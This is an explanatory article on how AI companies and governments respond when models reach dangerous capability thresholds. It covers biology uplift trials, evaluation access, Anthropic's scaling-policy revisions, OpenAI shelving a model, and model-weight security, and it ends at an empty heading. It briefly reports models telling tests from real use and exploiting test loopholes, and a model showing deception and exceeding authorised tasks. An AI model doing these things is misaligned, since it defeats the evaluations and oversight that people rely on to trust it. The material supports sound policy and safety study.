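# Governance responses to AI models that reach dangerous capability thresholds, and why governments have been slow to adopt them

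## Capability thresholds and the responses proposed when a model reaches one

When tests show that an AI model could give serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or could act outside its developers' control, the developer can add safeguards and release it anyway, offer it only to selected customers, or withhold it. A government can ask for a say in that decision or pass a law that gives it one. Since 2023 AI companies have been writing down in advance what they would do, and most of the debate's vocabulary comes from their documents. Governments have moved more slowly, and unevenly. By December 2026 the European Union and a few American states had binding rules, and the US executive branch had restricted particular models within days, but Congress had passed no law on when or how the executive may restrict a model.

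This section concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The label is a poor measure of danger because it depends on how a model compares with others, and a model does not become safer when newer ones overtake it. Companies and governments therefore usually tie their decisions to a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, set in advance, at which stronger safeguards or restrictions should apply. The developer or an outside group checks whether a model has reached the threshold by running a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. A developer's published policy linking thresholds to safeguards is called a safety framework.

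### The threshold for biological weapons

The companies come closest to agreeing on biology. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the policies of six of its members: Amazon, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT). Their thresholds are nearly the same. Each depends on whether the model significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with what they could manage using other resources. The Forum calls this the "non-expert uplift" threshold, where uplift means the extra ability a person gains from the model.

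Nobody has put a number on "significantly". The Forum concedes that developers still have to judge for themselves how much uplift is too much, which makes it hard to compare one company's findings with another's. The companies also use different baselines. As of May 2025, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources available in 2023, and assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year to work. OpenAI's baseline was the tools available in 2021, and Amazon's was whatever research and tools the public could currently get. If the baseline moves, each new model may pass because it adds only a little to the one before, even though the series as a whole gives a novice a lot of help. A fixed baseline avoids that problem but gradually stops reflecting what attackers can already get.

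Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a moving baseline. Before launching its model Beam, the company gave novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, to test whether Beam helped them more than Kimi K3, a rival Chinese model. The company acknowledges that the test had few participants, one large outlier and no laboratory work, and that the results were not statistically significant. It still concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, which seems a stronger claim than such a small comparison can support.

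### How evaluators measure uplift

The cheapest evaluation is a set of exam questions that the model answers alone. Models do very well on these. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that a leading model beat 94 per cent of expert virologists on one test of virology troubleshooting. But a high score does not show that a novice could do such work with the model's help. To test that, evaluators run an uplift trial. They give one group the model and another only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do the same tasks.

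*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a working laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone through five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. There was no real difference between the groups: 4 of the 77 people with the models completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent).

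The more detailed results are less reassuring. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the group with models than in the group without them. A pooled estimate put the success rate on a typical task at 1.4 times as high with models, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have reduced novices' chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

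The results are different for work done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave novices a range of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest, and those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat the experts on three of the four question sets for which expert scores existed. Only 57 people took part, but the effect is large. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work.

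One common explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical laboratory skill that people can't learn from text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the transcripts and notebooks from the 2025 trial and traced part of the gap to participants using the wrong materials or methods. In one task, participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA, a step done entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right pieces, but the notebooks show that only 29 started their last attempt with both the right pieces and the right method. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent if all 56 are counted. The models had often given bad advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

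A reassuring trial result therefore holds only for a limited time, and a developer that waits for proof of uplift may get it after the model is already out. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by an international team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, multiple developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. These developers treated doubt as enough to trigger safeguards, which most of the frameworks do not.

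### Compute thresholds and risk thresholds

Lawmakers have often preferred compute thresholds, which are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set one at 10²⁶. A developer can work out the number of operations before training starts, which is an advantage over any test of the finished model.

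Training compute is a poor measure of danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that better algorithms let a small model do what once took a large one, and that many large models may have only harmless abilities. The Forum would use compute only as a first filter. That filter is also becoming more likely to miss dangerous models, because developers now get much of their improvement after the initial training, partly by letting a model compute for longer before it answers, and a training total does not include those later operations.

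A risk threshold goes straight to the harm, by combining its probability with its severity. Aviation regulators work this way, with limits on the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. For an AI model, the expected extra harm from release would be roughly

N × (p₁ − p₀) × S

where N is the number of people who try to cause the harm, p₀ the chance that one of them succeeds without the model, p₁ the chance with it, and S the damage from a success. This is the quantity people actually care about, and hardly any of its terms has a reliable value. Nobody knows N. S could be a few deaths or a pandemic. The 2025 laboratory trial spent eight weeks comparing p₁ with p₀ and could not settle which was larger.

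A capability threshold is based mainly on the gap between p₁ and p₀, which evaluators can at least test, rather than on the product. It ignores how people will access the model, so a model behind strict account checks is rated the same as one that anyone can download. Meta has tried a fourth approach, an outcome-based threshold, which starts from a catastrophic scenario and depends on whether the model would "uniquely enable" it. Read strictly, "uniquely" could exempt a dangerous model as soon as a second one can do the same.

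### Why a test can miss a capability

Tests can miss a dangerous capability by chance. A model that succeeds at a task once in twenty tries will fail every run of a ten-run test about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6), while an attacker can keep trying. Testers may also prompt a model poorly. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them, so the novices were not drawing out the models' full ability. A refusal can also be mistaken for an inability. Some models can tell a test from real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as increasingly common, along with models exploiting loopholes in tests, and warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

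Outside evaluators have all these problems and also depend on what the developer lets them see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels of access so that companies and regulators could at least say which one they mean.

At AL1, evaluators can question the model, read its answers and written reasoning, use a version without refusal training, and switch off the filters, but they learn little about how the developer built the model. AL2 also lets them retrain the model on their own data, see the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, and read a detailed account of the developer's test methods. Retraining can reveal abilities that safety training hid but did not remove. The probabilities help with the once-in-twenty problem because evaluators need fewer runs to get a steady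 estimate. AL3 also lets evaluators inspect the model's internal computations and read the developer's full test reports and transcripts.

AL1 and AL2 allow evaluators at least 20 business days, a minimum taken from the EU's code of practice for AI developers, and AL3 allows more. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, had about a week, less than even the lowest level allows. Charnock and colleagues thought the companies could clearly provide AL2, but they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried AL3-style access on a model with private weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can run and alter).

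When outside evaluators get wider access to a model, trade secrets can leak, staff have to supervise the evaluators, and the release may be delayed. An evaluator with an unrestricted model could also misuse it. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these problems by keeping the weights on their own servers and borrowing controls from audits in other industries.

### Ten possible responses

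The table lists the main responses proposed for when a model tests positive for a dangerous capability. A developer can adopt most of them alone, and if no law exists, their adoption depends on the developer. Licensing, however, requires a government with legal authority.

| Response | What it prevents | What it costs | Who could impose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring, account checks) | Misuse through the developer's own service, until someone finds a jailbreak, a way around them | Blocks some legitimate biologists and security staff | Developer; regulator |
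| Staged access (selected users first) | Early use by attackers, while defenders prepare | Lost sales; someone has to pick the winners | Developer; government by agreement or order |
| Withheld release | All public use, though not theft or misuse inside the company | The model's revenue and public benefits; a rival may release an equivalent | Developer; government with power to block |
| Weight security | Theft of the model, and with it the loss of every other safeguard | Slower research, expensive controls, no open release | Developer; regulator; government as a customer |
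| Halted development | More capable successors, and new dangers inside the company | Idle computers; a lead handed to whoever carries on | Developer; legislature; several governments by treaty |
| Reporting to government | Officials learning of a danger only after release | Staff time; secrets in more hands; no effect on the model itself | Developer voluntarily; legislature |
| Outside audit | Mistakes and wishful readings in the developer's own tests | Delay and some risk of leaks | Developer by contract; regulator |
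| Licensing | Release, or training, without government approval | Delay even for harmless models; an expert agency to pay for | Legislature |
| Recall | Further use of a hosted model after a late discovery | Customers lose a service they rely on; useless for downloaded copies | Developer; government with power to order it |
| Liability | Carelessness, if developers expect to pay for harm | Slow lawsuits; damages may exceed what the company owns | Legislature; courts |

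### A model that can break into company networks

In a hypothetical case, a developer's testers put a new model inside a copy of an ordinary company network six weeks before launch and tell it to take control. It succeeds without help in three out of ten attempts. If attempts on real companies succeeded at the same rate and were independent, an attacker who used the model against ten companies would take control of at least one about 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

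A model's weights are worth stealing once it reaches a dangerous capability threshold, whether or not the company releases it, so securing them cannot wait for the release decision. OpenAI's framework accordingly requires security controls during development and safeguards before release for a model at its "High" level, which means a significant increase in an existing danger. At "Critical", which means an unprecedented kind of danger, the company must have safeguards in place during development, regardless of its release plans. Halting development would prevent a more capable model but leave the existing one on the company's servers.

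With stronger safeguards, the developer could launch the model on time. The model would refuse to attack networks, and the developer would close suspicious accounts. But a security team testing its own network makes much the same requests as an attacker. Filters strict enough to stop a patient attacker who splits the job into harmless-looking requests would also block the security team. Staged access avoids this problem by screening users instead of requests. For example, the developer could give the model to operating-system makers and hospital security teams for three months so that they can repair the vulnerabilities it finds. This works only if they repair them quickly, and firms left off the list face the wider release unprepared. If the developer withholds the model altogether, nobody can use it to find and repair vulnerabilities, and the protection lasts only until a rival releases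 something similar.

Reporting to the government does not change the model. Officials could warn power companies or run their own tests, but without legal powers they could only ask the developer to wait. An outside audit would change how much anyone should trust the figure of three in ten, since it might find that better tools raise the figure to seven in ten, or that the copied network is easier to attack than a real one. Under licensing, the developer would give the results to an agency, and the launch date would depend on an official's judgement. That official would need staff who can tell how difficult a test network is to attack.

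If testers miss a dangerous ability and a customer discovers it a month after launch, a developer that hosts the model can shut it down the same day, though this also disables every product built on it. A developer that has published the weights cannot recall them. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) includes the precaution of deploying models in small or reversible ways before large or irreversible ones. Liability applies only after harm has occurred, but the prospect of paying for break-ins is meant to give developers a reason to run a second round of tests. However, a victim would have to prove that the model was responsible, and an attack across a whole industry could bankrupt the developer long before every victim is paid.

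### From the first company policies to Seoul

Under an if-then commitment, a developer agrees in advance that if a model reaches a capability threshold, it will add specified safeguards or stop. This avoids starting the argument over what to do just before launch, when the money has been spent and the date announced. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, introduced the concept in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, including a promise to pause, and OpenAI followed in December.

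The British list of practices came in between, days before the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government wanted thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It suggested lower "buffer" thresholds, so that developers would act before a model reached the dangerous level. It also suggested that companies tell governments when a model met a threshold, and again before deployment. The paper states explicitly that none of this was compulsory.

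At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and China's Zhipu, committed to some of the proposed responses. They signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), agreeing to publish safety frameworks that identify the risks they would treat as intolerable. In the most extreme circumstances, according to the UK government's announcement, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below their thresholds. Companies would set those thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate". Governments made a vaguer commitment, with 27 countries agreeing to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

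Four more companies signed later. The December version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published policies. All twelve include safeguards on deployed models and provide for their own revision, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Only nine contain capability thresholds. Nine give conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development, each one more than in METR's count of the previous March. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades the companies, found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

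## Anthropic's promise to pause, and why it was withdrawn

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first of the twelve frameworks. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a 2023 statement for the British government, Anthropic called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally. It dropped the promise in February 2026 because of what it expected the next thresholds to require. Until then, it had never had to choose between pausing and breaking its word, because the one time its test results required stricter safeguards, the safeguards were ready.

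### The 2023 design

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. It defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. ASL-1 was for models that plainly could not cause one, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models that showed early signs of dangerous ability but were too unreliable to be much help, and Anthropic put Claude 2 at this level. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training an ASL-3 model, and to do the same for each higher level.

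Each level had two sets of safeguards. Containment measures, mainly security against theft, had to be ready before Anthropic trained a model of that level. Deployment measures had to be ready before anyone, including Anthropic's own staff, used the model. If Anthropic became able to build models that it could not yet protect, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

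Anthropic promised to test a model every three months, and also each time its effective compute (a measure of training effort that gives credit for better methods) grew fourfold. The tests were meant to trigger early, with a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, training would stop while staff checked whether the test had been too strict. If it had, they would write a better one and resume training. Otherwise, training would stay paused until the safeguards were ready. If a model had already passed the next level, executives would lock down its weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

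Under this version, Anthropic could not use rivals' behaviour as an excuse. A footnote ruled out counting other companies' models as part of the baseline risk, because that could start a "race to the bottom". The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic would use it only after consulting governments. However, the board could amend the whole policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

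Anthropic began amending the policy in October 2024 with version 2.0. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), this version lengthened the interval between tests to six months and dropped the sixfold margin, which the company thought the science of evaluation could not yet support. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that version 2.0 also widened the emergency exception. It now allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold without equivalent ones, or was about to. In March 2025, version 2.1 ended the promise to define each level before reaching the one below it. When Anthropic first used the ASL-3 safeguards two months later, those for ASL-4 were still largely undefined.

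### Claude Opus 4 and the first ASL-3 safeguards

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, prompted them. In the system card, the test report that accompanies a model, Anthropic describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only basic internet resources scored 25 per cent on average, and people who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 per cent, or 2.53 times as much. For Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, the ratio was 1.70.

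Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant extra risk and that 2.8 or less would be acceptable. Opus 4 was just within the acceptable range. If the control group had averaged 22 per cent instead of 25, the ratio would have passed 2.8, and both groups' averages had a margin of 13 points either way. On the other hand, every participant made critical errors, and a written plan is weak evidence of what someone could do in a laboratory.

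The other tests were inconclusive. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50 per cent would have counted as ruling out ASL-3 ability and a score above 80 as confirming it. Given five attempts at each, Opus 4 scored 83 on one and 72 on the other. Deloitte's specialists questioned the model for three days and found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but also mistakes that would have caused many attackers to fail. Sonnet 4's scores on the virology tasks, 55 and 63.5, were both in the uncertain range, and Anthropic kept it at ASL-2, so much of the final decision was evidently a matter of judgement.

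So Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 without knowing whether the model had crossed the threshold. By then its policy required them unless the company could show that a model was far enough below the threshold. *Activating ASL3 Protections* adds that starting early let Anthropic develop and refine the safeguards before it needed them, and that it might remove them if later tests showed the model did not require them. Nine months later, the company still could not say whether the risk was high or low.

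For users, the main change was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read prompts and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of material on biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the classifiers were aimed chiefly at universal jailbreaks, which work on one request after another, because building a weapon would take long and repeated help. They were not meant to stop someone from looking up a single fact, such as the formula for sarin. Anthropic expected some false alarms on legitimate questions and offered exemptions to organisations it had vetted. It also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, which it hoped to fix within days or weeks. It tightened security around the model's weights too, but shortly before the launch it had amended its policy so that the security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated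 insiders.

Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who later led the policy's rewrite, thinks the company's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without something like it. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the work needed help from people across the company, many of whom had other priorities. He is unsure whether the result justified the effort. Although he is an insider, his account is fairly good evidence that a self-imposed rule can change what a company does, at least when the rule requires something achievable with reasonable effort and expense.

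### What version 3.0 removed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. The opening summary of version 2.2 (2025) had called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 has no such sentence. It also drops the series of higher safety levels and uses "ASL" only for protections that already exist.

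Anthropic also replaced a threshold that its models were approaching. Under version 2.2, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that ruling this out now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. The threshold in version 3.0 is much higher. A model would have to be able to achieve in one year what took two years at the 2018 to 2024 pace of AI progress.

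Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy's list of risks, along with hacking, which earlier versions had listed as under assessment. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic gave no explanation. Because hacking was removed, the policy had no threshold for the ability that later led Anthropic to offer its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders.

For the risks that remain, version 3.0 separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from the steps it thinks every developer should take. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the second set if other developers do not follow it too.

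| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic technical training in making chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that use or theft of the model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Significant help for expert teams in making new weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Extend those safeguards to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument, allowing for well-funded attackers |
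| A chance for an AI system to commit serious sabotage, for example while helping to train its successors | Describe the system's abilities, the monitoring and the risk in public reports | Make a strong argument that the system will not do so |
| Automation, or dramatic acceleration, of AI research | Pursue ambitious security research; log all critical development work; test the models' behaviour; submit reports to outside review | Make a strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious insiders (including the chief executive) and the model itself |

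Williams and Freund see this as a change in Anthropic's starting point. The company used to begin with strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors did not match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and will add to them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delaying development and deployment in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the automated-research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then wait until it could make a strong case that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it lost its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case. It would then wait until its own protections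 were as good as theirs. If only one competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

Neither commitment applies if several companies are close together and one is careless, the situation Anthropic says it wrote version 3.0 to prepare for. The commitments also do not cover a model that could help a novice build a biological weapon but could not automate research. Anthropic has promised to maintain ASL-3 safeguards for such a model, but Williams and Freund think it is unclear whether the company would pause if it could not maintain them.

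Anthropic replaced the old promise with new duties to publish. It must keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that are not "hard commitments" but on which it will grade itself. Every three to six months it must issue a Risk Report that covers its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve these reports. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. In that case, Anthropic must use the report to compare itself with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

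Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The reviewers see almost everything and can publish their disagreements, but they cannot block a release. Karnofsky explains that hardly anyone has experience with such reviews, impartial reviewers are hard to find, and the company had too little time to refine the conditions for requiring a review. Anthropic began pilot reviews before any were required.

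Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 but did not restore the promise to pause. Version 3.1 stated explicitly that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. Under the current wording, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, which commits it to very little. Version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers, so management no longer controls both decisions. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new weapons as the ability to replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

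Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July, changed the automated-research threshold again. A model now crosses it if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Automation that only keeps progress from slowing does not count as a doubling. Both remaining promises to delay and the requirement for outside review depend on this definition. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

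### The argument that pausing alone would not help

Anthropic defended the rewrite by arguing that the danger to society comes from all developers together. If one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. On this view, pausing alone might make the world less safe.

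Anthropic originally hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act too. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explains why that did not happen. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Slower studies gave ambiguous results, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available. Meanwhile, governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. The higher safety levels might also have required protection that no company can provide by itself. RAND, an American research organisation, says that meeting its top standard for securing model weights is "currently not possible".

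Karnofsky adds that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to meet the requirements in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models severely enough to have a similar effect. Because the evidence is so uncertain, he expects a company that paused to raise the alarm would look deluded, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thinks the leader in a race is more credible when it proposes that everyone slow down. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but doubts anyone can specify them well enough in advance to make a commitment.

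Karnofsky's most persuasive argument is about how the promise affected Anthropic's own risk assessments. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop work, so its staff felt enormous pressure to find that the model had not. Karnofsky does not think they made unreasonable calls, but he wanted the pressure gone. Anthropic removed it by withdrawing the promise to pause. It could instead have let someone outside the company decide whether a model had crossed the line, and version 3.0 says that third parties would ideally judge developers' safety arguments.

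The rest of the argument depends on two predictions, that rivals would not follow a pause and that governments would not respond to one. Anthropic's experience somewhat supports the second, since its activation of ASL-3 produced no wider action. But a company that adds filters and launches on time sends a much weaker signal than one that stops. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted collective action. They think a Risk Report that called the risk unacceptable and then justified deployment would not get the same reaction. They also argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning for it harder than it has. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, an online forum, one critic made a similar point more angrily, arguing that political will partly depends on what the leading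 developers tell the public. Another commenter replied that publishing risks and industry-wide recommendations was already a way of encouraging regulation.

The angriest dispute there was over whether Anthropic had broken its word. One commenter recalled more than a dozen occasions on which employees had said the policy bound the company. Another said people had made career decisions because of the promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also treated the change as going back on commitments. Karnofsky replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy and that he had seen few specific examples of people relying on it, though he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. The documents mostly support the critics. In 2023 Anthropic told a government that it was acting unilaterally, and it stated in its policy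 that rivals' dangerous models would not excuse its own. From October 2024 the wider exception made the promise conditional, but it was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct people who thought the promise was binding.

Williams and Freund first viewed version 3.0 rather negatively but became more positive. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. They also value the Risk Reports, although Anthropic will mostly be assessing itself. They still worry that other companies will weaken their commitments and cite Anthropic as the excuse without publishing anything in return.

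Those commitments were weak to begin with. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by Stelling, Murray and colleagues in December 2025, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Almost none of the companies had set numerical limits on the risk they would accept or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. A low score means that outsiders have little to hold a company to, but it does not prove that the company behaves carelessly, because the reviewers assessed only documents.

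### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Seven months after Anthropic withdrew its promise, OpenAI dropped its plan for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

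The decision presumably cost OpenAI some sales, but the delay was short, and the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. OpenAI had held back one product, whereas Anthropic's old policy could have stopped the training of more capable models until the safeguards were built. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait, since customers do not want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. But a model that can help with a biological weapon may be an excellent product for nearly all its buyers. A developer can also hope to correct bad behaviour in the next version, while a dangerous ability will probably get stronger.

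OpenAI's decision is evidence that a company will sometimes give up a launch because of its own test results, even when no law requires it. Anthropic's record with Opus 4 suggests that a company will adopt safeguards before it is sure it needs them. Neither company has shown that it would pause for long while its competitors continued, and Anthropic now says it will not promise to. In both cases, the company set the standard and decided whether its model had met it.

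## Security requirements for model weights, and models anyone can download

A developer can withhold a model, filter its answers or choose its customers only while nobody else has the weights. A thief who copies them can run the model on private computers, where the developer cannot monitor or block its use. Training the model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection, because anyone with the weights can retrain it to comply. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that a thief could distribute the unrestricted version widely.

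Theft also saves nearly all the cost of building the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, someone with the weights needs only enough computing power and the model's basic design, which is harder to keep secret than the weights. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent for about 750 words. It also counted at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two: Meta's in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

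### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, AI companies and the security industry, and defined five levels by the attacker that each should stop.

| Level | Attackers the security should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and malicious insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
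| SL5 | The same agencies when the theft is a top priority |

Many of the measures limit who can access the weights. RAND recommended keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems, but the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. At SL3, staff would work through interfaces that let them use a model without copying it, since most tasks don't require reading the whole file. At SL5, the developer would isolate the weights and physically limit how fast data can leave the network. The files are so large that this limit would give the security team time to notice someone copying them. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file takes nearly twelve days to copy.

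Since then, researchers have mostly worked on SL5, which RAND considered out of reach in 2024. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the level into detailed requirements for data centres. An essay by some of RAND's original authors, published by the American think tank IFP, proposes a national programme to reach it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) addresses a gap in the original scheme. A rival who learns how a developer trained its model may be able to build an equivalent without the weights. That knowledge is in documents, code and people's heads, and an employee can pass some of it on in a short conversation.

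### What the developers promise

The leading companies describe their security in different terms. OpenAI ties its controls to its "High" level. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's scale, recommending roughly SL2 for models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and higher levels for models that could speed up AI research. Anthropic uses its own ASL-3 standard, which Williams and Freund say is the minimum it still guarantees for models past its chemical and biological thresholds. Anthropic also promises security research and logging for models that could automate research, but these measures would not necessarily stop a state from stealing the weights.

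ASL-3 security was meant to stop most attackers, including criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that attack many targets at once. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, reported that the measures for Claude Opus 4 included limits on outbound traffic. But on 14 May 2025, eight days before the model's launch, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against employees who already had access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic called these employees "sophisticated insiders" and described the change as minor.

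Critics objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened its standard just before having to meet it. They also pointed out that Anthropic had not disclosed how many employees the exception covered. If it covered only a handful, the change was small, but if it covered most researchers, the standard no longer applied to the people best placed to steal the weights. RAND's SL3 includes insider threats, so Anthropic's standard was weaker in this respect. There is a reasonable case for leaving insiders to a higher level, since stopping a trusted engineer is much harder than stopping an outsider, but that does not address the timing of the change or the lack of figures.

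Outsiders can check little beyond the wording of a company's security policy. RAND accepts that companies cannot responsibly publish all their security plans, since the details would help attackers, but it warns that one team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond the company. Independent auditors can test a sample of the controls and try to break in, but they may not be able to tell whether someone has already stolen the weights, because copying them leaves the original in place.

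### Copying a model through its answers

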